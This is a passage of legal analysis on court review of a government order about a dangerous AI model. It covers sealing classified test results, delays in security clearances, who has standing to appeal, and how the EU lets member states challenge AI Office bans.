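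The test results would be too dangerous to publish, so the court would have to seal them. It could let the amicus, the intervenor's outside lawyers and a few named scientists read them if they promised to keep them secret, and let them consult one another afterwards. If the government had classified the results, these people would also need security clearances. The executive branch grants those, and an administration that wanted the order struck down could delay them. Drawing up a list of lawyers and scientists with clearance before any dispute, as the surveillance court does, would make such delays harder.

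If the court overturned the order, the agency would not appeal to the Supreme Court and the amicus would not be able to. An intervenor could try, but it would need a concrete injury of its own. A state might point to the cost of preparing for an outbreak, but the justices might find that too speculative. Congress could create a separate federal office to continue the case, but a president who could dismiss the office's head could stop it from doing so.

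The EU handles this last problem better. If the AI Office banned a model and the EU's General Court overturned the ban, any member state could appeal on a point of law, even if it had taken no part in the case. If the Commission itself lifted the ban, a member state could ask the court to annul that decision without showing any particular harm to itself, which is a more general right than any American state has.
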